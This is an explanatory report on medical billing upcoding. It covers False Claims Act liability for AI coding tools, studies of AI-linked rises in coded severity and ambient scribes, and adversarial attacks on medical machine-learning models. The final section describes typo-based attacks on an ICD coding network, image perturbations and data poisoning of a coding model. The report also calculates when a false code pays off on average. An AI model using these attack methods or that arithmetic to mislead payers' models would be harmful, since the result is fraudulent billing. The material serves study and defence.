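The Act also covers anyone who knowingly avoids repaying the government, including by keeping an overpayment. A hospital that accidentally bills an unsupported diagnosis can therefore break the law if it later discovers the error and keeps the money. According to Frier Levitt, the inspector general's guidance applies similar reasoning to plans that search charts for codes to add but do not remove the unsupported ones they find.

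### Who knows when software proposed the code

Software cannot "know" anything in the legal sense, so liability depends on the people and companies that built, bought and used it. A coder who accepts a suggested code after seeing that the chart does not support it has actual knowledge. More often, nobody checks the code closely. In *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026), the law firm O'Melveny expects the government and whistleblowers to argue in such cases that a provider accepted the output without meaningful review by a physician.

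The American Health Law Association's *Blame It on the Bot* (2025) suggests how the three-part definition might apply. A company might show reckless disregard by using a coding tool without trying to understand how it chooses codes, or deliberate ignorance by refusing to investigate a suspicious rise in revenue.

The argument about revenue is the stronger of the two under the Supreme Court's definitions. A finance director who sees billing for D62 double in the month the software went live has reason to suspect an error, and not checking would be a choice. A small clinic that trusted its vendor and never thought about errors was not conscious of any risk, so recklessness is harder to prove. The Court did not decide whether a clinic is reckless if it misses a risk so obvious that it should have noticed.

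The software also leaves evidence of what a provider knew and how it responded. McGuireWoods' *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026) points to audit logs, exception reports and records of overridden suggestions. A log in which doctors accept nearly every suggestion within two seconds would help the government, while a log of rejected suggestions and regular spot checks would help the provider. Ruttinger's *Avoiding False Claims Act Landmines in AI-Assisted Coding and Medical Billing* (2025) warns that an algorithm that applies one coding rule to thousands of visits can put every resulting claim in question.

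Software vendors can also be liable, because the False Claims Act covers those who cause others to submit false claims. A 2024 ruling in *Schieber v. Holy Redeemer* concerned software for home health care, which Medicare then paid for partly by the number of therapy visits. According to Arnold & Porter's *"Upcoding" in the Code* (2024), a whistleblower alleged that when a clinician entered 12 visits, the software displayed a message that the next payment level began at 14, with a prompt asking whether to make changes. The prompt allegedly reappeared if the clinician declined.

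The vendor replied that its prompts were true statements about payment thresholds and that it never altered patient data. The judge let the case go ahead, ruling only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The prompts mentioned only changes that would raise payment or avoid a cut, and they appeared only after the clinician had decided how many visits the patient needed. A coding assistant that searches charts for missing high-value diagnoses but never for unsupported ones is one-sided in the same way.

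### When a false code pays

A hospital that falsely adds D62 gains $5,198. If the payer spots the code and takes back the difference, the hospital is left with what it would have been paid without the code. Repayment alone therefore gives a hospital no financial reason to avoid false codes, because it keeps the extra money from any that go unnoticed.

The False Claims Act changes the sum. With a penalty of $10,000, the hospital would owe 3 × $5,198 + $10,000, or $25,594. On average the false code pays off if

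chance of detection and proof × $25,594 < $5,198,

which means a chance below about 20%.

The chance that a hospital pays the full $25,594 for a false code is the product of several probabilities. Suppose the payer reviews 5% of these claims, the reviewer rejects the false code half the time, and the government can prove in one in ten of the rejected cases that the hospital knew the code was false. The hospital then pays the full $25,594 on 0.25% of its false codes and only repays the $5,198 on another 2.25%. The average cost is $64 plus $117, or $181 per false code, against a gain of $5,198. These probabilities are invented, but the gain would still far exceed the cost unless they were much higher.

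Billing an office visit one level too high gains the clinic perhaps $30, and the Act's fixed penalty raises the potential cost to $10,090. A 0.3% chance of paying that much would be enough to make the higher code unprofitable on average, but a single inflated visit is unlikely to attract a review because paying someone to read the chart can cost more than the $30 at stake.

The calculation leaves out legal fees, damage to reputation and exclusion from federal programmes, which a hospital may fear more than the damages. Studies that Leder-Luis and Malani review suggest that enforcement prevents far more spending than it recovers. One set of settlements of about $1.9 billion prevented roughly $19 billion of further spending. Lawsuits are less effective against small firms, which may not have the money to pay.

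Software can add the same false code to 1,000 claims as easily as to one. The hospital would gain $5.2 million, but could owe $25.6 million if one lawsuit covered all the claims. A jump of 1,000 claims with the same code is also easier to notice than a single false claim. A surgeon who accepts the software's suggestion signs the record, and so shares the risk but usually not the payment.

### Hospital upcoding before AI

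Hospitals were already responding to these incentives decades before language models. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) studied Medicare patients with pneumonia and respiratory infections. The two diagnoses are often hard to tell apart, but Medicare paid about $2,000 more for respiratory infections. From 1989 to 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive DRG rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals and 37 points at hospitals that had converted to for-profit status. Non-profit hospitals in markets with many for-profit competitors upcoded almost as much as those competitors.

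Sicker patients could explain some of the rise. But the share fell significantly after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity drew attention to the practice, and there is no reason to think these made pneumonia less severe.

Leemore Dafny's 2005 paper, *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used a 1988 change in Medicare's rules that raised the prices of some diagnoses much more than others. Hospitals moved patients into the diagnosis codes whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did so more. She found little sign that they admitted more patients with those diagnoses or treated them more intensively, so in Leder-Luis and Malani's terms this was a change in billing rather than care. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, estimated that upcoding after the change could raise a hospital's operating margin by five percentage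 points or more. Hospitals with the most room to upcode were also more likely to get new, for-profit management.

Coded severity also rose in the following decades. The Angry Bear blog post *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Payment Growth* quotes a study of hospital discharges in five states from 2011 to 2019. The number of stays in the highest severity tier rose by 41%. The researchers estimated that it would have risen by only 13% without changes in coding behaviour, after adjusting for patient and hospital characteristics and length of stay. The difference includes fuller documentation as well as false codes.

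Audits find much less upcoding. Leder-Luis and Malani cite research on Medicare audits that found signs of it in 0.5% of hospital stays and 2.5% of physician services. The estimates differ partly because they define upcoding differently. Auditors check whether the chart supports the code, so a hospital that trains its doctors to write "acute" before "blood loss anemia" will usually pass, even though its bills have gone up.

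### How insurers gain from added diagnoses

Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton used county averages to measure how much Medicare Advantage raises its members' risk scores. Comparing its members directly with people in Original Medicare is unreliable because different people choose private plans. If a county's residents only switch from one system to the other, their average health stays the same, and so should their average risk score. But the average rose as more residents joined private plans. MedPAC summarises the 2020 result as risk scores growing about 6% faster than in Original Medicare in a member's first year, and about 2% faster in the second.

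Plans find many of the extra diagnoses in two ways. In a chart review, a plan searches old records for conditions missing from the provider's claims. Plans increasingly use AI to pick the charts most likely to yield revenue. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks about the member's health, often at an annual check-up or in the member's home. Some of the diagnoses from these assessments are based on what the patient reported.

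MedPAC counted the diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews or health risk assessments, with no record of treatment that year. In 2023, those from chart reviews brought plans about $24 billion and those from health risk assessments about $15 billion. The combined total was about $34 billion rather than $39 billion, presumably because some diagnoses came from both. Home visits produced only about a fifth of the assessment money. For 2027, CMS proposed to stop counting most chart-review diagnoses that a plan cannot tie to a specific visit, according to Frier Levitt.

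MedPAC's latest estimate is that Medicare will pay plans $76 billion (14%) more in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in Original Medicare. Only $22 billion of this comes from coding. Another $57 billion comes from favorable selection, meaning that plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. The remainder reduces the total by about $3 billion.

The coding figure comes from a projection that members' risk scores are 10% higher than those of similar people in Original Medicare. CMS cuts all plan scores by 5.9%, which leaves them about 4% too high. The estimate was $38 billion for 2023 and has fallen since, mainly because CMS phased in a new risk model that drops or limits the conditions plans coded most aggressively. MedPAC has also lowered its figure for 2025 from about $40 billion to $28 billion, though the American Hospital Association still cites the older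 figure.

The $22 billion is not an estimate of fraud, because it includes accurate diagnoses that doctors in Original Medicare would not have reported. It also leaves out false diagnoses that are equally common in Medicare Advantage and Original Medicare, since these do not widen the gap between the two.

Extra diagnoses also help a plan compete. In MedPAC's illustration, two plans cover identical patients at the same cost, but one codes more diagnoses and has a risk score of 1.03 instead of 0.97. That plan can offer each member $52 a month in extra benefits, while the other can offer only $15. In 2024, eight of the ten largest insurers coded at least five percentage points above the level the cut offsets, while 16% of members were in plans that coded below it and so lost money.

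The industry disputes these numbers. A memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2% (Buck, 2026, *MedPAC*). MedPAC's method assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally ill on average in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. If private plans attract sicker people within those groups, the method wrongly attributes the difference in illness to coding.

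MedPAC cites a 2025 study that partly tests that assumption by using test results and medical records instead of billing codes. It found that diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage than in Original Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Another study looked at the diagnoses that determine payment and found obesity recorded 96% more often, and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often, among Medicare Advantage members.

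## Whether AI tools have raised medical bills

In commercial insurance, an extra diagnosis on a hospital claim usually costs the insurer money, and insurers now argue that hospitals' AI tools are adding diagnoses and driving up bills. At first they made this case mostly with anecdotes and in earnings calls, according to Becker's *BCBS study*, a trade news report. For example, the chief executive of Centene, a large insurer, told investors that some emergency departments had suddenly begun to find sepsis in everyone who came in with a fever, Roy and S K reported for Reuters.

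In 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, published two studies of claims data. In both, hospitals classed more of their patients as complicated cases than before, and insurers paid more as a result. Claims do not record whether a person or a program proposed a code, so the role of AI is an inference.

### Anemia after childbirth

Wennberg and colleagues published the first study in March. They used commercial inpatient claims, dated April 2022 to March 2025, from insurers with about 62 million members. They looked only at DRGs with severity tiers and called a stay complex if a CC or MCC had moved it into a higher tier.

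The study then compared the 10% of hospitals with the largest growth in complex stays with the other 90%. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the first group and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the second. Some of the second group's rise is seasonal, because the study starts in a spring quarter and ends in a winter one, and complex stays were more common at these hospitals in autumn and winter than in the following spring. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025, the share rose by 9.5 points in the first group and 2 points in the second.

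Maternity stays stood out, particularly those with code D62, the anemia code from the bowel surgery example. The researchers compared the code with blood transfusions, which insurance claims record reliably.

| Hospitals | Mothers with code D62, spring 2022 | Early 2025 | Mothers transfused, spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Those where use of D62 grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
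| The rest | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

If more mothers had bled heavily, transfusions should have risen along with the diagnosis. In the fast-growing group, the diagnosis rose by 8.3 per 100 admissions and transfusions by 0.4. The researchers concluded that these hospitals had changed their coding and that their patients had not become sicker.

The comparison is good evidence that severe bleeding did not triple, but much weaker evidence that the added codes were wrong, because most mothers with this code never had a transfusion. Even in spring 2022, at least 85% of them had none. Shawn Stack of the hospital finance association HFMA made this objection in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). Staff often manage anemia after childbirth with monitoring, iron or observation, and the coding rules allow a condition to be reported if it led to treatment or closer monitoring. An iron tablet or a repeated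 blood count is hard to find in an inpatient claim, so the researchers could not check for the care that most of these patients would have received.

One insurer audited maternity charts at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in complex coding in the country. The share of mothers there with code D62 had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Working with its own obstetrician, the insurer found that fewer than 20% of the cases it reviewed met clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

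This audit is the strongest evidence of upcoding in either study, but it covers one extreme hospital system, and the auditor had money at stake. Wennberg and colleagues do not give the number of charts, the criteria or the hospital's response. If the audited charts were typical, fewer than 5 in 100 mothers at this hospital system met the criteria. That could still be more than the 2.9 in 100 who had the code in 2022, so the hospital system may have gone from missing some real cases to reporting many false ones.

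### From extra codes to dollars

To estimate the cost, the researchers calculated what insurers would have paid in 2024–2025 if the share of complex stays had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. For example, if insurers pay $12,000 for a simple stay and $20,000 for a complex one, and the complex share of 10,000 stays rises from 51% to 55%, the 400 additional complex stays cost $8,000 more each, or $3.2 million in total.

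This method removes the effect of rising prices, but it attributes every additional complex stay to coding, including stays by patients who really were sicker. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that coding accounted for about 20% of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or a little under 2 percentage points. They put the cost of the anemia code in maternity stays at $22 million over the study period. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's own web article, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the same $22 million as the cost of a single year.

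The web article also contains two much larger estimates. The association suggests that AI coding tools may account for about $663 million of insurers' inpatient spending, and that more aggressive coding may account for $1.67 billion or more of their outpatient spending. The association gives no method for either estimate, and neither appears in the study. The study did not examine outpatient claims, so it cannot support the outpatient figure, which is 72% of the two combined. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, gives a combined total of about $2.3 billion and says both parts "may be tied to" such coding. HFMA's news report repeated the total but stated that AI-enabled coding "drove" it.

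### The September study and the overlap

The association estimated in its second study, released on 24 September 2026, that more complex coding in 2024 and 2025 cost Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers $942 million more than if coding had stayed at its 2023 level (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). About 70% of this, $653 million, came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying groups. The share of stays classed as complex rose from 37% to 40% (The News International, 2026, *AI tools for health generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). These shares are lower than in the March study, probably because the September study also counted stays in DRGs without severity tiers.

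The main example this time was major bowel surgery, where diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33% between early 2023 and late 2025. Anemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association pointed out that a single laboratory value can be enough to suggest such a diagnosis, which makes it easy for software to find.

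| | March study | September study |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Commercial inpatient | Inpatient |
| Years compared | 2024–2025 with 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 with 2023 |
| Main example | Anemia after childbirth | Anemia and other complications of bowel surgery |
| Inpatient estimate | $663 million, published alongside the study | $942 million |

The two inpatient estimates almost certainly overlap, because both come from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers and cover 2024 and the start of 2025. The $942 million looks like a later estimate of largely the same increase, so adding it to the March total would count much of the inpatient money twice. The $1.67 billion outpatient estimate does not overlap with the $942 million, because the September study left out outpatient care.

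Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers cover more than 100 million people, so $942 million over two years comes to less than $5 per person per year. The sums can be much larger for a single hospital.

### Sicker patients, older gaps and new rules

The American Hospital Association (AHA) offers a serious alternative explanation for the rise. It argues that routine surgery has moved to outpatient clinics, so the patients who still need a hospital bed are sicker on average. The share of complex stays can then rise even if every hospital codes as before. Commercially insured patients are also getting older and have more chronic disease.

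As evidence, AHA cites a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But the index is the average weight of a hospital's DRGs, so it rises whenever coders record more complications, whether or not patients are sicker. Care has moved to outpatient settings at most hospitals, so that shift does not explain why a tenth of them pulled away from the rest. It also cannot explain the maternity figures, since most births still take place in hospital.

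Earlier undercoding fits the maternity figures better. At the hospitals with the fastest growth, 4.0% of mothers had the anemia code at first, about half the rate elsewhere, so nearly half of the rise only brought these hospitals level with the others. According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, not every hospital's documentation team reviews maternity records, and those that do often find this kind of anemia, especially after cesarean births. A hospital that started reviewing these records in 2023 would have reported many more cases even without AI.

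The rest of the rise took these hospitals to 12.3%, well above the others. That could be the right rate if the other hospitals miss cases too, but only a review of charts at many hospitals could show this. The one audit in the study suggests otherwise.

LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies that sell coding tools make a similar case. They say their software corrects years of poor documentation and that the billing system is at fault. The strongest version of the argument is that insurers agreed to pay more for patients with complications, so a hospital whose notes omitted real complications was underpaid, and software that finds them only helps it collect what the contract already allowed. On this view, if one blood test can change a bill by thousands of dollars, insurers should change what they pay for.

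This defence holds for accurate codes that affected care. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that others raise the payment without making a difference to a patient's care, according to Bot Mutiny. If the increase is a correction, it should level off once hospitals have filled the gaps in their records, which future claims could test. The fast-growing group was still rising in early 2025.

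AHA's last explanation is that coding guidelines changed, and it cites updates to the rules for visit levels and to diagnostic coding systems. The rules for visit levels set clinicians' fees and don't affect a hospital's DRG payment, so they could explain part of the outpatient increase but not the inpatient one. AHA doesn't cite any change to the rules for the anemia code.

### Which hospitals used which tools

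Wennberg and colleagues point to timing, since coded severity rose in the same years in which hospitals were buying AI tools, but they did not sort hospitals by whether they used AI. The timing also fits less well than they suggest. They treat 2022 and 2023 as the period before significant AI adoption, but by the last quarter of 2023 the fast-growing hospitals had already gained 7.4 of their 13 points. Unless these hospitals adopted AI earlier than most, something else caused much of the rise. The five-state study of hospital discharges found that coded severity had also climbed through the 2010s.

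AI use alone also can't explain why the surge in the study was concentrated in 10% of hospitals, because about half of the hospital respondents to a 2024 survey that the researchers cite were already testing or using such tools. A few products or settings may raise codes sharply, or these hospitals may also have been changing their documentation in other ways.

For its web article, the association looked at hospitals that had announced their use of AI, or whose vendors had announced it. At one, coded complexity rose by 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the same state. This result comes from a single unnamed hospital, and an announcement may come months before or after staff begin using a tool. Hospitals that made no announcement may have been using the same software, which would make any comparison less reliable.

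Association officials were more cautious in interviews than the association's headlines were. Luke Chalker, its head of data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools are "playing a role". *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. She allowed that there may be "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely. The March study did not match hospitals by their patients, so it cannot show that the fast-growing ones were similar to the rest.

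A better test needs the date each hospital or doctor started using a tool, and a comparison group that had not yet started. Researchers have run such a test for ambient scribes in one health system.

### Ambient scribes in San Francisco

The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) gave 2,018 physicians access to one of two commercial ambient scribes, starting in August 2023 and more widely from March 2024. Physicians chose when to use the scribe, and UCSF did not ask them to see more patients in return.

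*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.9 million outpatient visits from January 2023 to April 2025. Its analysis of individual visits excluded those with no note, those with a second author on the note and those billed by multiple clinicians. This left 1,202,734 visits by 341,711 patients to 1,565 physicians, of whom 698 adopted an AI scribe and 867 did not. Visits with adopters made up 15% of the sample.

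They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same weeks. For example, if adopters went from 30 to 33 relative value units (RVUs) a week while non-adopters went from 30 to 31, the estimated effect would be 2 RVUs. Comparing each physician with their own earlier weeks removes fixed differences such as specialty. The model also removes changes that affected everyone in a given week and adjusts for the type and length of visit, the payer and the patient's other illnesses.

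| Outcome | Change associated with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RVUs per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| RVUs per physician per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per physician per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| Share of claims with a denial | No difference | |

The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which makes it more plausible that the scribe caused the later difference. Holmgren and colleagues value the increase at $3,044 a year per physician. They multiply 1.81 units a week by 52 weeks and by about $32.35, Medicare's conversion factor for 2025, so the increase would be smaller for a physician who sees patients for only part of the year.

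Most of the extra revenue seems to come from additional visits rather than higher codes. The study's totals imply roughly 7 to 10 visits per physician per week, a low number because many doctors at a university hospital see patients only part of the time. Billing rose by 0.04 units per visit, which adds 0.3 to 0.4 units a week, less than a quarter of the total weekly increase of 1.81. At Medicare rates, the 0.04 units add about $1.30 to the average visit. If one visit level is worth one unit, this is equivalent to moving 1 visit in 25 up a level.

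The study does not show whether those visits justified the higher level, because the researchers measured what physicians billed and did not compare the bills with what happened during the visits. A more complete note and an inflated one produce the same extra units. Holmgren and colleagues list this among the questions for further research.

The unchanged denial rate is weak evidence either way. For most claims, payers see only the codes, so they are usually no more likely to deny an inflated visit level than an accurate one. An insurer that pays for a visit at a lower level than billed may not record this as a denial. The data also end in April 2025, and insurers may have become stricter since.

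Physicians chose whether to adopt the AI tool, so those who already planned to see more patients may have adopted it sooner. The study also covers only one academic health system, where doctors may have less reason to raise their billing than in a practice that pays them per unit of work.

To separate accurate coding from upcoding, researchers could ask coders to listen to recorded visits and assign levels without seeing the bills. They would need several coders per visit, because the two qualified people in Oracle's test often disagreed about the level.

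### Visit levels at six other health systems

Trilliant Health, a firm that advises providers, insurers and drugmakers, studied claims from six large hospitals and health systems that had publicly announced that they used ambient scribes. HFMA reports that visits at all six shifted toward higher levels between 2018 and 2024, by differing amounts.

The rules for office visits changed during the study period. Since 2021, clinicians have been able to choose a visit level by medical decision-making or total time alone, without counting items of history and examination. AHA's point about guidelines therefore applies here, and visit levels might have risen even without scribes. HFMA's report mentions no comparison group of systems without scribes, so it is unclear how much the scribes contributed.

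Trilliant's researchers think fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would take a conspiracy among tool makers or among physicians at unrelated health systems. They suggest that doctors used to code too low, perhaps because they feared prosecution under the False Claims Act. The conspiracy argument is sound for fraud, but it does not rule out upcoding. If several health systems use scribes that record minor complaints as problems the doctor addressed, their visit levels can rise together without anyone planning it.

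### What vendors report

Companies that sell these tools report much larger gains. Wennberg and colleagues collected examples from press releases and customer case studies, and Axios' *Future of Health Care* includes one for Suki, a maker of ambient scribes. Vendors or their customers selected all these results, and none has a comparison group like the one used in San Francisco.

| Product | Type | Customer | Reported gain |
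|---|---|---|---|
| Ambience | Ambient scribe | Not named | $13,000 a year per clinician |
| Ambience | Ambient scribe | John Muir Health | 4% increase in coding complexity |
| Suki | Ambient scribe | Not named | Up to $1,000 a month per provider |
| Arintra | Autonomous coding | Mercyhealth | 5.1% more revenue |
| SmarterDx | Chart review before billing | University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences | $5.3 million a year in new revenue |
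| SmarterDx | Chart review before billing | McLaren Health Care | $11.3 million a year in new revenue |

The figure for Suki comes from a case study by KLAS Research, a firm that evaluates health software. Ambience's figure is more than four times the San Francisco estimate. Prices could explain part of the gap, because Holmgren and colleagues valued the extra units at Medicare rates and commercial insurers generally pay more. Vendors also tend to publicise their most successful customers.

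Despite these weaknesses, the vendors' figures support part of the insurers' case. A hospital that gains $11.3 million a year from software that looks for missing diagnoses is billing more. The vendors say the hospital was owed that money, so the disagreement is over whether the added codes are accurate.

Vendors are also better placed than insurers to measure the effect of their tools. A company that sells chart review software can count the diagnoses its software proposed and the ones the hospital accepted, and can calculate how much each changed the bill. If the company also published how many unsupported codes its software had removed, outsiders could judge whether the software corrects errors in both directions.

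### What insurers and officials expect

Insurers already account for higher coding in their cost forecasts. The consulting firm PwC predicted in June 2026 that medical costs for employer plans would rise by 9% in 2027 and named providers' AI software and scribes as one of the largest causes. PwC attributed the effect more to coded severity, the mix of cases and the amount paid per claim than to patients using more services, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026).

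Olsen (2026) reports in *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* that nearly 70% of the health plans PwC surveyed ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends inflating commercial costs. This is the opinion of the companies that pay the bills, not a measurement of how much the tools added. But if insurers build that opinion into next year's premiums, employers and workers will pay for the expected increase whether or not it occurs.

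Medicare's administrator, Mehmet Oz, also expects AI to raise costs at first. In September 2026 he said it would "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term, but that the long-term savings would be worth it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

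## Small changes to notes and codes that mislead a model

The extra codes in the billing studies came from software working roughly as its makers intended. Someone could also alter a note or a claim to make the software err, and computer scientists call such an altered input an adversarial example. They have built adversarial examples for medical image classifiers, an early coding model and insurance fraud detectors, but no one appears to have published an experiment on the kind of coding system hospitals use today.

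### What counts as an adversarial example

Suppose a model f turns an input x, such as a discharge summary, into an output f(x), such as a list of codes. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that someone has chosen so that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), while the distance between x and x′ is at most ε.

The limit ε keeps the change small. The model's output for x must also have been correct, and the correct answer must be the same for x′. Otherwise the new output might be correct.

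A small edit to a clinical note often changes the correct code, as adding "acute" to "blood loss anemia" does. A model that changes its code in response has made no mistake. If the word is untrue, the surgeon is at fault for writing a false record. A note is an adversarial example if an edit that leaves its medical content unchanged, such as a misspelling, makes the model add or drop a code.

Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, endorses a broader definition that includes any input an adversary supplied to influence a model, however ordinary the input. Under that definition, a billing clerk who tries different codes until an insurer pays would be attacking the insurer's model. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates a model's error from a provider's choice among codes that are all true.

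### What "small" means

An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. The limit ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

Text can't be changed in such tiny steps. Researchers instead count the characters or words they have edited, or calculate the share of words that differ between the two versions. These measures don't capture how much the meaning has changed. Changing "moderate" to "severe" malnutrition alters one word but changes the diagnosis, while replacing twenty words with exact synonyms changes nothing that should affect the coding.

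In a list of codes, the smallest change is to add, remove or replace a whole code. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, attacked models that predict future illness from past diagnoses. They measured the size of a change by the number of codes altered, and allowed only substitutes from the same ICD-9 category. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, attacked models that predict survival, and argued that a count is not enough because some codes carry much more information about a patient than others. Neighbouring ICD-9 codes can also contradict each other, such as those for type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which almost no patient has together. *SurvAttack* therefore allowed only substitutes that often occur with the original code, and used another model to check that the altered history resembled the real one.

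These rules keep an altered history plausible, but it can still be false, as when a claim includes a code for a disease the patient does not have.

### Kinds of attack

Data poisoning alters the examples a model learns from, whereas an attack at the time of use alters the input to a finished model. A poisoned model can give wrong outputs even for unaltered notes. Faulty training data can have the same effect without an attacker. If a vendor trains a coding model on a hospital's old claims, and many of them include D62 without support in the chart, the model will learn to propose D62 too readily.

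Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. With full access (a white-box attack), the attacker can calculate which parts of an input most affect the output. Without it (a black-box attack), the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results, or design the change on a similar model and hope it works on the real one. A hospital may have full access to coding software that it runs itself, but it sees only an insurer's decisions, which reflect fixed rules and human reviewers as well as the insurer's model.

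An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any mistake, while a targeted attack must produce an output chosen in advance, such as a code list that includes D62. This difference matters most for billing because most codes add nothing to the payment on a given claim, and a random error may remove a code that raises it.

### Why billing seemed a likely target

Samuel Finlayson, then a student at Harvard and MIT, and several co-authors brought this problem to the attention of doctors and policymakers, first in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) and then in the journal Science in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019).

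Their argument starts with the financial motive. Providers and payers want opposite results from a claim, and payers increasingly use machine learning to judge it. Fraud and upcoding were common long before payers used these models, so the motive already exists. Experts also often disagree about the right diagnosis, so an attacker who alters only borderline cases is hard to catch. Hospital software is slow to change, so a known flaw could persist for years. In 2013, many US hospitals still used the 1978 edition of the diagnosis codes.

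Finlayson and colleagues also saw that an attacker might not have to lie. Someone could choose codes or words that are "individually truthful but in combination yield anomalously high reimbursement". The 2019 article gives two illustrations:

- **Codes.** The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to bill the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It recommended billing the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Each of those codes is true, and so is the one left out.
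- **Words.** An imaginary insurer's model rates a patient's risk of opioid abuse as high. The doctor changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence", and the rating drops to low.

The first case is real, but it does not show that anyone misled a learning model. A fixed rule against the combination would have produced the same refusals, and a provider that avoids a known rule is gaming that rule without exploiting a model's error. The second case is invented, and its change of wording also changes the diagnosis, because ICD-10 has separate codes for alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence. Finding words that change a model's output without changing any code is harder than the example suggests.

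### What they tested on images

The experiments were all on images. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. They then altered the test images, either by changing every pixel too slightly for people to see or by adding a visible patch designed to push the classifier toward the wrong answer. As a control, they tried a patch cut from an ordinary image that the classifier had rated very confidently.

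| Test images | Accuracy, eye | Accuracy, chest | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change, full access to the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change, designed on another model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, full access to the model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Designed patch, designed on another model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

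The results without access to the target model are the most worrying, because a real attacker would rarely have the insurer's model. But the substitute model had the same architecture as the target, so the attacker still knew a good deal about it.

Finlayson and colleagues only predicted attacks on claims review. They imagined a dermatologist who alters photographs of moles so that an insurer's software approves unnecessary surgery, and an insurer that alters eye images so that fewer patients qualify for treatment. They wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found sophisticated attacks of this kind in health care. In an FAQ, Finlayson added that he knew of no insurer or regulator that used image software to approve payment, and that adversarial attacks were far from the biggest worry about machine learning in medicine. He was more concerned, for example, about models that fail on new groups of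 patients.

Matthew Lungren, a radiology AI researcher at Stanford, thought the scenarios far-fetched. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). His objection is strong for coded claims, since a provider willing to lie can simply bill a false code. It is weaker for a provider that wants to avoid false statements, and for insurers' language models that review free text. The same facts can be worded in many ways, so text leaves more room than a list of codes for changes that mislead a model without adding a false statement.

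### Typos in discharge summaries

A year later, Raja and Tuwani (2020) ran the first test on a coding model in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*. They trained a convolutional network, a type common before today's language models, to predict the 50 most frequent ICD-9 codes from discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston hospital records.

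The researchers had full access to the network. For each summary, they calculated which word most affected the network's error, tried typos that a person might make at a keyboard, and kept the one that increased that error the most. They repeated this for up to 30 words. In a comparison run, they picked the words at random.

Their measure was top-5 precision, the share of the network's five highest-ranked codes that the human coders had also assigned.

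| Words misspelled | Words chosen at random | Words chosen by effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.592 | 0.549 |
| 20 | 0.574 | 0.462 |
| 30 | 0.567 | 0.377 |

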